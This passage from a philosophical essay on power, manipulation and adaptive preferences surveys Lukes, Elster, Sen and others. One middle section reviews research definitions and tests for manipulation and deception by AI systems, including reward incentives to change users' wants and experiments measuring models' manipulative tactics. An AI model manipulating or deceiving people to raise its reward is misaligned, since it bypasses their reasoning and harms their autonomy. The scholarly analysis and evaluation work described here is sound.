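These objections lead to a practical problem, the *paradox of emancipation*. If A produced B's wants, she can't free herself by acting on them. Someone else has to act for her, on behalf of interests she does not recognise, and that person then has power over her too. The blog Social Theory Applied quotes David West's charge that Lukes does not escape the paradox, and also quotes West's proposed remedy. West would say that A exercises power when he intrudes on how B forms her interests. We could then say that the father exercised power over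 his daughter even if we didn't know whether she would have been better off as a lawyer. But we would have to say what counts as intruding, which is hard because every child forms her interests under somebody's influence.

In 2005 Lukes gave a more modest account, denying that there is one definitive set of real interests. He said that the right standard depends on what an investigator is trying to explain, and that she must be able to justify her choice. Someone explaining why workers accept capitalism, for example, may look at their material interests. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum looks at central human capabilities, the things people must be able to do and be to live a fully human life.

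Lukes also took an example from Nussbaum, in which women who joined development groups in Andhra Pradesh, India, soon stopped valuing traditions of deference. He counts this as evidence about their real interests if a researcher can show that the groups were not putting new pressure on them. This test lets a researcher investigate Benton's worry about C, but it does not explain why autonomy should be the standard. If the standard can vary, one investigator might ask whether the father reduced his daughter's income, and another whether he reduced her ability to plan her own life. They could reach opposite verdicts about the same upbringing.

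Colin Hay found the phrase "false consciousness" condescending, since it casts ordinary people as dupes and an academic as the one who sees through the illusion. Lukes kept the phrase but narrowed its meaning to the power to mislead, which includes censorship, disinformation, and presenting something as natural when it could be otherwise. He stressed that such power is never more than partly effective. He quotes the philosopher Susan Bordo, who points out that a woman may make a clear-sighted decision to have cosmetic surgery, because her income and happiness may really depend on how she looks.

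On this narrower meaning, false consciousness is easier to establish when it concerns facts. Anyone can check the daughter's belief that law schools don't admit women. But if she believes that the law is a contemptible profession, there may be nothing to check her belief against, and the dispute about real interests arises again.

Baumann and Cramer (2017), in *Power, Soft or Deep?*, object that Lukes's original test is circular. B's preferences are under the influence of power if she had no genuine choice, and she had no genuine choice if she was under the influence of power. This circularity would defeat the test if B's preferences were the only evidence of whether A's power was absent, but sometimes there is other evidence. Crenson could see that several companies shared East Chicago before he asked what its residents wanted. But it is hard to say where one would look for a place free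 of a power as diffuse as a whole culture's view of women.

### Power that nobody intends

Gary's silence could have come about without anyone at US Steel planning it. Dowding and the political theorist Brian Barry hold that I am lucky, not powerful, if other people further my interests without my intending it or doing anything to bring it about. Lukes replies that such cases are sometimes among the most effective forms of power, because a company whose reputation alone keeps its critics quiet does not need to act.

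In 1974, Lukes had dropped the requirement that power be exercised intentionally, and allowed that institutions could exercise it as well as individuals. But the party exercising power must have been able to find out what it was doing. A company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over the public even if its scientists don't know of the danger, provided they could have discovered it. Cigarette companies did not exercise this power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful.

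The economist J. K. Galbraith arrived at a similar idea, which he called *conditioned power*. He contrasted it with condign power, which works by force and punishment, and compensatory power, which works by reward. Under conditioned power, people submit because they have come to prefer submission, and neither side need be aware of this. The conditioning is explicit when it comes from persuasion or education, and implicit when a culture makes submission seem normal and proper. Social Theory Applied contrasts this with Lukes's account because it takes the powerful party in that account to act intentionally, but Lukes rejects that assumption in his text.

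If no one intends the result, something else has to explain why people come to want what suits their rulers. Jon Elster, a philosopher and social theorist, argued that showing that rulers benefit from their subjects' resignation does not show that the benefit explains it. He also doubted that rulers could produce resignation on purpose, because he thought any deliberate attempt to create that state of mind would prevent it.

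Lukes agreed that showing who benefits from a desire or belief does not explain it, but he saw no reason to think deliberate attempts to shape desires and beliefs must fail. As a counterexample, he cited John Stuart Mill's account of Victorian marriage. According to Mill, men wanted wives who obeyed willingly, so they used the whole of girls' education to teach them that submission was both their duty and their nature.

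The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu offered an explanation that needs no such plan. Children pick up ways of standing, speaking and judging that fit their social position, and they keep following these habits without conscious thought. Lukes admired Bourdieu's descriptions but questioned whether the claim that society is "inscribed" in bodies is more than a suggestive metaphor. In *Lukes on power*, Daniel Little makes a similar complaint about Lukes, who he says analyses what the word "power" means but offers little about the institutions and resources that give some people power over others.

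### What Lukes changed in 2005

By 2005 Lukes thought his original definition "entirely unsatisfactory". It described power by what A does to B, but power is a capacity, and a person can have it without ever using it. The definition also covered only domination, which he now regarded as one kind of power among several. His book was about how the powerful secure the compliance of people they dominate, a narrower subject than its title suggested.

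Lukes also conceded that power over someone need not harm her. Baldwin notes that Lukes's examples include teaching and parenting. His 1974 definition had handled such cases badly. He had asked then whether A could exercise power over B for B's own good, and he saw two possible answers. One was that A's power over B would end as soon as B recognised her real interests, a view that tyrants could use as an excuse. The other was that B always has a real interest in her own autonomy, so nearly all control over her against her will would harm her. He chose the first, though the second attracted him. On the revised account, the chemistry teacher has power over her pupils without dominating them.

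Lukes now says, borrowing a phrase from Spinoza, that domination leaves people less free to live as their nature and judgment dictate. He accepts that people will keep disagreeing about what someone's nature and judgment dictate, partly for moral and political reasons. He also gave up the assumption that a person has a single set of interests. A believer who refuses a life-saving treatment on religious grounds has an interest in staying alive and another in living by her faith, and we cannot tell from the idea of real interests alone which comes first.

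Baldwin would go further and take interests out of the definition of power altogether. He follows Dahl, who argued that we can define the two separately and still say everything we could before about how they are related. We would then use investigation or moral argument to decide whether A's power was bad for B. Lukes has replied that if we need the concept of interests to understand power, we may have to face the difficulties it brings.

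Baldwin's proposal has a practical advantage for measuring influence over wants. People who disagree about the daughter's real interests could still agree on how far her father changed her ambitions, because that is a question about cause and effect.

### Power over the will

Baumann and Cramer distinguish power over behaviour from power over the will. A exercises power over B's behaviour by holding her arm down at an auction so that she can't bid. A robber exercises power over the will by threatening his victim, as does a buyer who offers a car's owner so much money that she sells it. Both change what the other person is trying to do. But the robber doesn't change the victim's preferences, since the victim preferred his life to his wallet before they met and still does.

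Baumann and Cramer therefore separate goals from preferences. In their usage, a preference is a fairly stable disposition to rank options, and a goal is what a person aims at, given her preferences and her beliefs about her circumstances. Someone may plan to walk on a sunny day and read on a wet one without changing her preferences. In an MDP, the reward function is closer to what they call preferences, because it stays the same while the best action changes with the circumstances.

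They criticise Lukes for using "wants", "desires" and "preferences" interchangeably. On his wording, the robber also shapes what his victim wants. They make a related criticism of the political scientist Joseph Nye, who popularised the term "soft power" for a country's ability to shape what others want. Many people move to the United States in search of prosperity, but they already wanted it, so the attraction has not changed their preferences.

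This distinction separates cases that Lukes assigns to the same dimension of power. If the father falsely tells his daughter that the law school has closed, she gives up her plan to apply but would return to it if she learned the truth. If he has taught her to despise lawyers, learning that the school is open makes no difference to her. Baumann and Cramer complain that Lukes doesn't explain how shaping beliefs and shaping desires are connected.

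Their own proposal starts from the observation that people's surroundings shape their preferences. A taste for skiing is more common in the mountains than on the plains, and people in the mountains don't need to be persuaded to acquire it. An influencer who controls someone's surroundings could therefore change her preferences without speaking to her.

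## Manipulation, persuasion and deception told apart

A person can change what someone else does or wants without having power over her. Robert Dahl defined A's power over B as A's ability to get B to do something she would not otherwise do. Baumann and Cramer object that, on this definition, A would exercise power over B just by asking her the time, because she would not have said "three o'clock" unprompted.

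They also deny that honest argument is power over the listener. If A convinces B with good reasons, B has to recognise that the reasons are good, which takes at least as much skill as presenting them. They compare A and B to a good driver and a good map-reader on the same trip, who have different abilities but no power over each other. In their view, the same is true of education if A uses no force or fraud in teaching B to value the arts.

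This seems right as long as A doesn't also control which reasons B hears. Suppose the father gives his daughter ten true reasons not to go into law and keeps quiet about ten equally good reasons to do so. Everything he has told her is true and relevant, but it is no longer obvious that he has only persuaded her.

### Five kinds of influence

*Rational persuasion* means openly giving B relevant facts and sound reasons, and it succeeds only if they hold up when she examines them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses this definition. The father rationally persuades his daughter if he tells her he hopes she will choose medicine and shows her figures on lawyers' working hours, and she checks the figures and changes her mind.

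*Deception* means causing B to believe something false, usually on purpose. The father deceives his daughter if he tells her that the law school has closed. A deceiver can also use true statements. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) imagine someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and tells her about real recent crashes.

The philosopher Allen Wood defines *coercion* as leaving B with only one acceptable option. The father coerces his daughter if he threatens to throw her out of the house unless she applies to medical school. Her judgment is sound when she gives in, because applying is the sensible response to the threat.

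*Education* builds B's knowledge, skills or judgment, and it often also changes what she wants, as when the chemistry teacher gives a pupil a love of chemistry. This definition concerns what B gains rather than how A influences her, so education can overlap with the other kinds of influence. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens new careers to her and makes her better at criticizing her own choices.

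*Manipulation* is the hardest to define. The father seems to manipulate his daughter if he reminds her every evening of what her parents gave up for her, until she can't think about law school without feeling like a traitor. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options unchanged and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals." If he is right, goal-averaged measures of power are poorly suited to detecting manipulation.

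People also use the word "manipulation" for changes to someone's options. The philosopher Joel Rudinow described a man who pretends to be suicidal to get a bed in a psychiatric ward. A police officer believes him and takes him to the hospital. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but hospital rules require her to admit anyone the police bring in as suicidal. The man has changed the officer's beliefs and the psychiatrist's options, so only the psychiatrist's POWER goes down.

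### What makes an influence manipulative

Noggle (2021) begins *Manipulation in Politics* by describing manipulation as a means of getting a person to do something she was not initially inclined to do. Honest argument can do that too, so a definition needs a further condition. Excluding rational persuasion and coercion still leaves the definition too broad. Someone who wears a suit to a job interview offers no argument and makes no threat, but few people would call him manipulative.

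Noggle adds trickery, which he first proposed in 1996. Beliefs, desires and emotions are subject to standards. For example, a belief should be true and an emotion should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone's mental states fall short of these standards. Shakespeare's Iago does this when he fills Othello with false beliefs and groundless suspicion.

In Noggle's 1996 version, the relevant standards are the influencer's own, so *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) classes the account as influencer-centered. On this view, a father who sincerely finds lawyers contemptible would not be manipulating his daughter by teaching her to despise them, because he is trying to give her what he believes is the right attitude. Jason Hanna would ask instead whether the attitude really is faulty. To say whether the father manipulated her, we would then have to know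 whether lawyers deserve contempt, which is as hard to settle as what her real interests are.

Nagging is a counterexample to both versions. A teenager who nags his mother for a phone doesn't trick her, and she knows what he is doing. Noggle replied in 2025 that such pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgment, which he also counts as a mistake. This fits a mother who gives in and regrets it, but not one who calmly decides that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone, even though the nagging is the same.

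Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits subliminal messages and framing tricks, as when a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation mentions the 90% survival rate but not the 10% death rate. It fails to cover open guilt-tripping, which can work on a daughter even when she knows that her father is trying to make her feel guilty and why.

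One could require only that manipulation hide some part of the influence, but then it matters which part. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, lists the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism and the way the message was produced as parts that could be hidden. If hiding how a message was produced were enough, all AI-generated text meant to influence people would be manipulative unless it was labelled as AI-generated.

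Other philosophers define at least some manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs the drug, but he takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Pressure isn't necessary for manipulation, though, because Iago manipulates Othello by misleading him, without pressuring him. Nor is it sufficient, because library fines put pressure on borrowers to return their books, and nobody thinks that libraries manipulate them.

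Klenk thinks manipulators are distinguished by their carelessness, or indifference. They choose a method because it works and don't care whether it shows the target any real reason to do what they want. The guilt-tripping father fits this description if he would say the same things whether or not his daughter owed her parents anything. A health authority that prints gruesome photographs on cigarette packets doesn't fit it, as long as it chose them because the danger is real. The account therefore avoids a common objection to views that count any appeal to emotion as manipulative.

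The job candidate in the suit is a problem for Klenk's criterion too. Klenk uses him as an example of influence that is not persuasion, coercion or manipulation. But the candidate may wear the suit only because interviewers like suits, without caring whether it gives them a reason to hire him, and the criterion seems to count that as manipulation.

Some philosophers have stopped looking for a definition of manipulation because every definition has met counterexamples. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that cases of manipulation only resemble one another, to varying degrees, and that the category has no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests that when someone complains of manipulation, we should in practice identify the feature of the influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether that feature is objectionable.

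### Criteria for AI systems

AI researchers need criteria they can apply to a machine, and there is no agreed way to establish what a machine intends. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines manipulation without reference to intent. It calls an AI system's message manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the system, for any of three reasons: the message bypassed the person's rational deliberation, it gave them a faulty mental state, or they faced a penalty from the system for not doing what it said.

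"Benefit" here means a gain by the system's own objective, such as a higher reward. Kenton and colleagues include this condition to separate manipulation from random error. They define deception similarly. The person reacts in a way that would make sense if something false were true, and her reaction benefits the system. Silence can count as deception, and so can a white lie told for her own good.

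They admit that their definition of manipulation may be too broad, since it could include a joke that depends on a brief false belief or a story that plays on the emotions. They would rather know about all such behaviour than miss some of it. Klenk objects that designers would then have to guard against too many things, most of them unrelated to what worries people about manipulation.

The benefit condition can also make the definition too narrow. Carroll and colleagues point out that a language model may learn manipulative behaviour by imitating text from the internet. If its training rewarded only accurate imitation, manipulating a reader would not improve the model's score, so the message it used would not count as manipulative under the definition.

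Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition. They identify four features that earlier definitions had used in various combinations, and they ask how a researcher could test for each:

| Feature | What it means | A possible test | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing the person would raise the system's reward in training | Draw a diagram of causes and look for a path from the system's actions through the person to its reward | It is often unclear how to draw the diagram, and a system may not act on its incentives |
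| Intent | The system behaves as if it were planning how to affect the person | Change how its actions affect her, and see whether it adapts so as to keep its influence | Researchers disagree about what counts as planning |
| Covertness | The person doesn't know how the system is trying to change her | Ask her, or find out how well she understands the system | She may be mistaken, and the question may suggest an answer |
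| Harm | The system makes the person worse off | Compare her with how she would have been otherwise | Someone has to choose the comparison and decide which changes are bad |

A video recommender can have an incentive to change what people want without intending to. If its training rewards the time people spend watching, it has an incentive to make them crave more videos. But it may never have learned how, in which case it doesn't act on the incentive.

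Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if she knows about it and doesn't agree. This wrongly classes the guilt-tripped daughter's case as coercion. She knows what her father is doing and hates it, but she can still apply to law school, so he hasn't left her with only one acceptable option, which Wood's definition of coercion, reported in the same paper, requires.

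They also reject the simpler view that any significant change in a person's preferences, or any intentional influence, counts as manipulation. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises is supposed to change its students, and they can consent to that change in advance.

More recent work has revised three of the four features. On intent, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing to an AI system its designers' or user's intentions, or the product's purpose. It also considers asking only whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence law.

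Sources disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone without her full awareness or understanding. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it by the exploitation of weaknesses in how people make judgments. It treats covertness as common but not essential, so open guilt-tripping can count as manipulation.

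Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. The process is harmful whenever someone tries to get around another person's capacity to reason, even if the attempt fails. The outcome is harmful only if the attempt succeeds and the change is bad for that person. The European Union's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes, and bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues want to test models before release, when a developer can observe what a model does but not yet what happens to its users.

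### What a measure would need to include

In the corridor with three doors, A talked B into wanting the third room, and B's POWER stayed at 3/4. Suppose we want a measure that gives different results for manipulation and honest persuasion. The information it has to include depends on the criterion we use to tell the two apart.

If manipulation is trickery, or anything else that damages B's reasoning, the measure needs a model of how B gets from what she hears to what she believes and wants, and a standard for doing this well. Probability theory provides a standard for beliefs. We could use Bayes's rule to work out how much the evidence should change B's belief, then compare her belief after the conversation with the one she should have reached. There is no comparable rule for how much she should come to value the third room.

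If manipulation is hidden influence, the measure needs a model of what B knows about A. Alan Strudler wrote that manipulation has its effect only because the person is unaware of how it works, so we could test for it by asking whether B would still choose the third room if she knew exactly what A was doing.

Criteria that depend on A's intent or carelessness require a model of how he chooses what to say, including what he would have said in other circumstances. One test for carelessness is whether A would have said the same thing if the third room had been the worst of the three by B's original goal. An honest adviser would have recommended a different room, but a manipulator would not have changed his advice as long as he expected it to work.

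A measure could also use whether B later endorses the change. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask its users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. This relies on the users' judgment instead of a researcher's. But whoever changes B can also cause B to approve of the change. For example, a daughter who has learned to despise lawyers will probably be glad that her father warned her about them.

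The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes rational persuasion as leading people to "authentically endorse" their new beliefs. "Authentically" would have to exclude approval that the influence itself produced. But it is as hard to say when B's approval is free of A's influence as it was for Lukes to say when her choices are. Asking for B's approval in advance avoids this problem, but it doesn't help with upbringing, because a six-year-old has no opinion about how her view of lawyers should develop.

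### Size and legitimacy

How much A changes B's mind is a separate question from whether he does it legitimately. Suppose B had a one in three chance of choosing the third room before A spoke to her, and a nine in ten chance afterwards. The change is the same size whether he described the room accurately or lied about it.

A manipulative attempt can also have no effect. If A lies to B about the room and she doesn't believe him, he hasn't influenced her choice, but he has still tried to get around her judgment. In experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues measured how often an AI model used manipulative tactics and how far people changed their beliefs and behaviour. They found that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict the amount of change. They call the amount of change "persuasive efficacy" because some people may have changed their minds in response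 to honest arguments in the same conversation.

Good results don't make an influence legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The friend may have been right to do it, but helping her without manipulation would still have been better.

An influence can also be very large without being manipulative. If a single adviser used honest arguments to persuade millions of people to want the same career, that adviser would have more influence over what people want than any father has, but someone who looked only for manipulation would find nothing wrong.

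## Adaptive preferences: when people stop wanting what they cannot have

People's wants can change without anyone persuading them. Suppose the father refuses to pay for law school but never criticizes lawyers. His daughter is miserable for a while. A year later she tells her friends that law is a dull profession and that she wouldn't go even if she were offered a place. Her father took away the option, and her wish for it then faded by itself.

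Elster called this *adaptive preference formation* in *Sour grapes* (1982) and developed the idea in a book of the same name a year later. Both titles refer to the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes, so he declares them sour and walks away. Elster used the fable to criticize versions of utilitarianism that judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if he gets no grapes, because he doesn't want any. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his not wanting them is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

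An *adaptive preference* in this sense comes from a causal process that the person doesn't notice. Wanting things one can't have is painful, and losing the want relieves the pain. Elster thought this relief, and not any benefit to their rulers, explained why subjects are often content with little.

Preferences can adapt without anyone intending the change. Lukes's account of power requires a party that could at least have found out what it was doing, but adaptation doesn't require one. If a flood destroys the only road to a school, the children who are cut off may stop wanting to go.

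### Adaptation, learning and planning

Learning can produce the same change of mind. Elster takes an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a farm labourer would rather earn less in the country than move to the city. If the labourer moves and comes to prefer the city, he may have discovered what city life is like, or he may just have got used to it. One way to tell is to send him back. He should still prefer the city if his preference came from experience, but it should reverse again if it came from habit and resignation. This test is only a rough guide, since an addiction can be irreversible too.

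In *precommitment*, people's wants match their options because they restricted the options to fit a preference they already had. Elster says some people marry so that they can't leave each other on a whim. But the restriction may later start to shape what they want, as when a couple stays devoted partly because divorce is difficult.

A person can also change her wants on purpose, as Stoic and Buddhist teachers recommend. Elster calls this *character planning* and thinks it can leave her autonomous. He expects a planner to try to see more value in what she can have, whereas adaptation tends to devalue what she can't have, often by more than necessary.

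Suppose B is in the corridor with three doors and values the rooms at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. If somebody locks the best room, she is frustrated, because the best one she can still enter is worth 0.4 less to her. If she comes to value the locked room at only 0.3, her frustration ends, but she still has nothing better than a room worth 0.5. If she learns to value the second room at 0.9 instead, her frustration ends and she is also better off. Elster came to doubt how far people can change their own preferences in this way. In the book's *Preface and acknowledgements*, he sees "hubris" in the idea of being master of one's own soul.

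Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never properly separates adaptation from planning. Elster calls adaptation a causal process, but planning has causes too. Calling adaptation unconscious doesn't help, because hunger is usually unconscious in origin and nobody thinks it threatens autonomy. Planning follows a preference about what to prefer, but adaptation can too. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman imagined a wife who wants to have only obedient desires, and so suppresses her dislike of washing dishes without noticing.

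Colburn proposes that adaptation involves *covert influence*, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference. This resembles the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, except that covert influence does not require anyone to hide it.

Adaptation also differs from wishful thinking, which changes how a person sees her situation rather than how she values it. A man who misses a promotion may tell himself, falsely, that his superiors fear his ability, which is wishful thinking, or that the top job isn't worth having, which is an adaptive preference. The fox is a slightly awkward example of adaptation because, in La Fontaine's French version, he says that the grapes are too green. He seems to be wrong about the grapes rather than to have lost his taste for them.

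### Freedom to do otherwise

Elster admits that he can't define an autonomous want, but he offers a way to rule out one kind of non-autonomous want. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it and free not to do it, and knows this, then necessity has not shaped her want, though something else may have, such as advertising or spite.

The fox fails this test. He wants to leave the grapes alone and is free to do so, but he isn't free to eat them. A fox who had never liked grapes would fail too, so failing the test doesn't prove that a preference is adaptive.

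Suppose a woman moves to the country and comes to dislike the city. If she knows she can move back whenever she likes, she passes the test, and her dislike must come from something other than being unable to return. If she can't afford to move back, she fails, and we would have to see whether she still disliked the city after living there again for a while.

Suppose, though, that she was stuck in the country for ten years and has just inherited enough money to leave. She is now free to live in either place, so she passes the test, but her dislike of the city may date from the years when she had no choice. Elster's claim seems too strong here. He suggests a remedy at the end of his essay, where he argues that "ethics needs history" and cites Aristotle's view that blame can depend on whether a person was free at an earlier time.

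A villager who has never wanted to hear an opera, and has no way of hearing one, also fails the test even though her preferences never changed. For such cases, Elster offers weaker evidence, namely whether she wants other things she can't have. If she longs for a tractor and a seat on the district council, her wants don't generally adjust to what she can get, and her indifference to opera is probably just her taste. But this is evidence about her character, and she might still have adapted to not having opera.

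Elster also tentatively proposes that when the available options change, a strict preference may turn into indifference, or indifference into a strict preference, but a strict preference should never reverse. The fox breaks this condition if he now prefers going hungry to eating grapes, but not if he has become indifferent between the two.

In one of Elster's examples, a free man would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once he is a prisoner, he prefers being a guard to being free, and being free to being a prisoner. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, but still preferred both to being a guard, Elster would have credited him with Stoic self-mastery.

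The condition is hard to apply because it requires knowing the person's preference ranking from before their options changed. It is also not sufficient, because learning can reverse preferences too, so someone has to establish that the change in options, rather than new knowledge, caused the reversal.

### What contentment is evidence of

Suppose a researcher visits a village without a secondary school and finds that the girls are content to leave school at eleven. Because girls elsewhere value secondary school, she infers that the village girls would value it too if they could go, and that the lack of a school has therefore suppressed their wish for one.

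The inference fails if the village girls differ from the others in what they know or what they like. Some may once have wanted to stay at school and stopped wanting to because they couldn't. Some may have watched an older sister board in town and learned that they wouldn't like it, and others may never have liked lessons. All of them would say that they are content, so if the researcher thought these three explanations equally likely before she asked, she should still think so afterwards.

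It is just as unsafe to conclude from people's contentment that nothing is wrong. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, calls it a serious error to treat the absence of protest as evidence that there is no inequality. He observes that deeply unequal arrangements often last because the people they disadvantage come to accept them as legitimate.

The researcher could learn more by watching what happens when a school opens. Even then, satisfaction may be a misleading guide, because it can fall as options improve. *The American Soldier*, a study of the US Army in the Second World War, found more frustration about promotion in the branches where promotion was more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that frequent promotions had given soldiers unrealistic expectations. Elster suggests that the soldiers may instead have lost their adaptive preferences and begun to want promotion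 once they had a real chance of it. The finding fits both explanations.

Elster thinks something similar may have happened in the Industrial Revolution. He imagines people who are content before it and prefer their old way of life to an industrial one. Industrialisation then gives them new wants, which grow faster than their incomes. They are now less satisfied than before, but they wouldn't go back. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to say they should have stayed as they were. Elster finds this unacceptable because they have also gained autonomy. He concedes that some of their frustration may have come from false hopes rather than new wants, which would weaken his argument.

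### The widows of Singur

In the fable of the sour grapes, the fox wanted the grapes before he gave up on them. Sen is also concerned with people who have had so little for so long that they may never have wanted more. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* therefore treats sour grapes as only one form of adaptation. Sen describes deprived people "cutting desires to shape" to avoid disappointment, so their hardship hardly shows in measures of happiness or satisfied desire.

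Sen's best-known evidence is a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out in Singur, near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine of 1943 (Lal and Seal 1949, *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*). In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen pointed out that 48.5% of the widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of the widows did. Nearly all of the difference came from the vaguer answer, "indifferent", which 45.6% of the widowers and none of the widows gave. The shares who said they were ill were almost the same, at 2.9% of the widowers and 2.5% of the widows. Sen took the contrast as a sign that the widows had got used to poor health and no longer thought of it as something to complain about.

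The figures can't establish this on their own. They record how people rated their health, not what they wanted, and they don't show that the widows were actually in worse health than the widowers. The two groups may also have differed in age. Jensen, in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, reports that about 55% of Indian women over sixty are widows, while only about 15% of men that age are widowers, partly because husbands are on average six years older than their wives. If the widowers in Singur were older than the widows, they may have been less healthy. Or the widows may have known they were unwell and thought it unwise to say so, which would be the kind of prudence Scott found among peasants.

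Death rates don't depend on what people think of their own health. Sen calculated in 1987 that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's. This is strong evidence that Indian women received worse care than men, though it doesn't show what the widows of Singur thought about it.

*Widowhood status, morbidity and mortality in India*, a later study, compared reported illness with deaths using surveys of 82,607 adults in 2004–05 and 2011–12. It found higher mortality among widowed people who reported an illness than among married people. This could be because widowed people don't report an illness until it is serious, or equally because they report it at the same stage and then get less help.

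Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi tested for adaptation more directly in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2016), which followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor and showed little sign of recovering while they stayed poor. This is evidence against any general claim that people get used to poverty, but it is weaker evidence about Sen's widows, because many of the Germans had been better off before and could see that their neighbours still were.

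### Whether adaptive preferences are defective

If contentment is poor evidence, one response is to rely on it less. Martha Nussbaum does this with her list of central human capabilities, which includes bodily health and control over one's surroundings. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she argues that a government should secure these capabilities for a woman even if she is content without them.

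Nussbaum accepts some adaptations. She thinks children who give up wanting to fly like birds are probably better off for it. Her list distinguishes these children from an undernourished woman who has stopped expecting enough to eat, so no one has to reconstruct how their wants changed. But someone has to defend the list to a woman who disagrees with it, which raises the same difficulty as Lukes's idea of real interests.

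In *Sour Grapes and Character Planning* (1992), as Colburn summarises it, Luc Bovens locates the fault in the fox's reasoning. The fox lowers his opinion of these grapes without reconsidering what makes grapes in general worth having. If he still thinks ripe, sweet fruit is good, his new preference doesn't fit his own reasons. Likewise, the daughter's contempt for law is suspect if she still loves argument and admires people who win cases. If she now cares more about healing people than about winning arguments, her reasons have changed along with her preference, and Bovens would find no such fault.

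The philosopher David Zimmerman objected that Bovens focuses too much on what the preferences are about, and so misses some kinds of adaptation. Bovens's criterion does seem to miss the cases that worry Sen most, because a woman whose whole outlook has adjusted to deprivation has preferences that fit her reasons.

Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. He would distinguish good ones from bad by the person's own appraisal. If the daughter becomes a doctor, thinks hard about her life at fifty and is glad of it, it would be strange to tell her that her preference for medicine is defective because her father once refused to pay for something else. But as with manipulation, whatever changed her wants may also have made her approve of them.

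In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader advises aid workers to talk to a woman before deciding that something is wrong with her preferences. A wife who eats last may want more food, but may have judged that she would lose the family's support if she asked for it. An aid worker who diagnosed a lack of autonomy would wrongly assume that she believed she should eat last, when she had accepted less food to keep that support. Khader thinks that a preference deserves suspicion if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing and she formed it in bad conditions, but that this suspicion should start a discussion in which she may correct the aid worker. Such a discussion seems a better way to find out about trade-offs than any survey, though it is less reliable if the woman needs the aid worker's help and says what she thinks the aid worker wants to hear.

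David Enoch, in *False Consciousness for Liberals* (2020), accepts that adaptive preferences involve a failure of rationality but doubts that this matters much morally. He focuses on autonomy, and argues that a preference can lack it because injustice helped shape that preference. Suppose two women have both stopped wanting to study law, one because she lives on a remote island and the other because the law schools in her country exclude women. Even if their states of mind were exactly alike, on Enoch's account only the second woman's preference would lack autonomy for this reason. A psychological test therefore couldn't settle whether her preference is autonomous, because the answer also depends on which restrictions are unjust. People who disagree about that would disagree about her autonomy.

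### Adaptation and measures of power

Elster remarks in a note that adaptive preferences reduce a person's welfare and freedom but not her power. He thinks that if she can bring about what she wants, it doesn't matter for her power that her wants have adjusted to what would have happened anyway. This agrees with the dispositional view that POWER is based on.

Adaptation is in one respect easier for goal-averaged measures to handle than persuasion. If somebody locks one of the three doors, B's POWER falls and stays lower, however content she becomes with the other two rooms. A measure of her satisfaction might show a full recovery.

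But if somebody unlocks the door ten years later, her POWER recovers at once, even if she has lost all interest in the room behind it.

A person who loses interest in one option can also lose others as a result. Sen describes household members as both cooperating and bargaining, and he argues that a member who values her own well-being less will tend to get a worse deal. Suppose a wife who was once unable to take paid work has stopped wanting it. She doesn't ask for it when the chance comes, so she has no income of her own to fall back on if the marriage ends. On Sen's account, lacking that income also weakens her position in the next disagreement. Her POWER would drop, as it does for the student who misses the entrance exam, but the drop wouldn't show that a change in her wants had caused it.

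## Freedom measures with and without people's actual preferences

Anyone who designs a measure of freedom or power has to decide whether a person's score should depend on what she actually wants. If it does, someone can raise her score by changing her wants to suit the options she has, but if it doesn't, her score stays the same when someone changes her wants. Philosophers met this dilemma when arguing about what freedom is, and economists met it when they tried to rank sets of options by how much freedom they offer.

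### Freedom as the absence of frustrated desire

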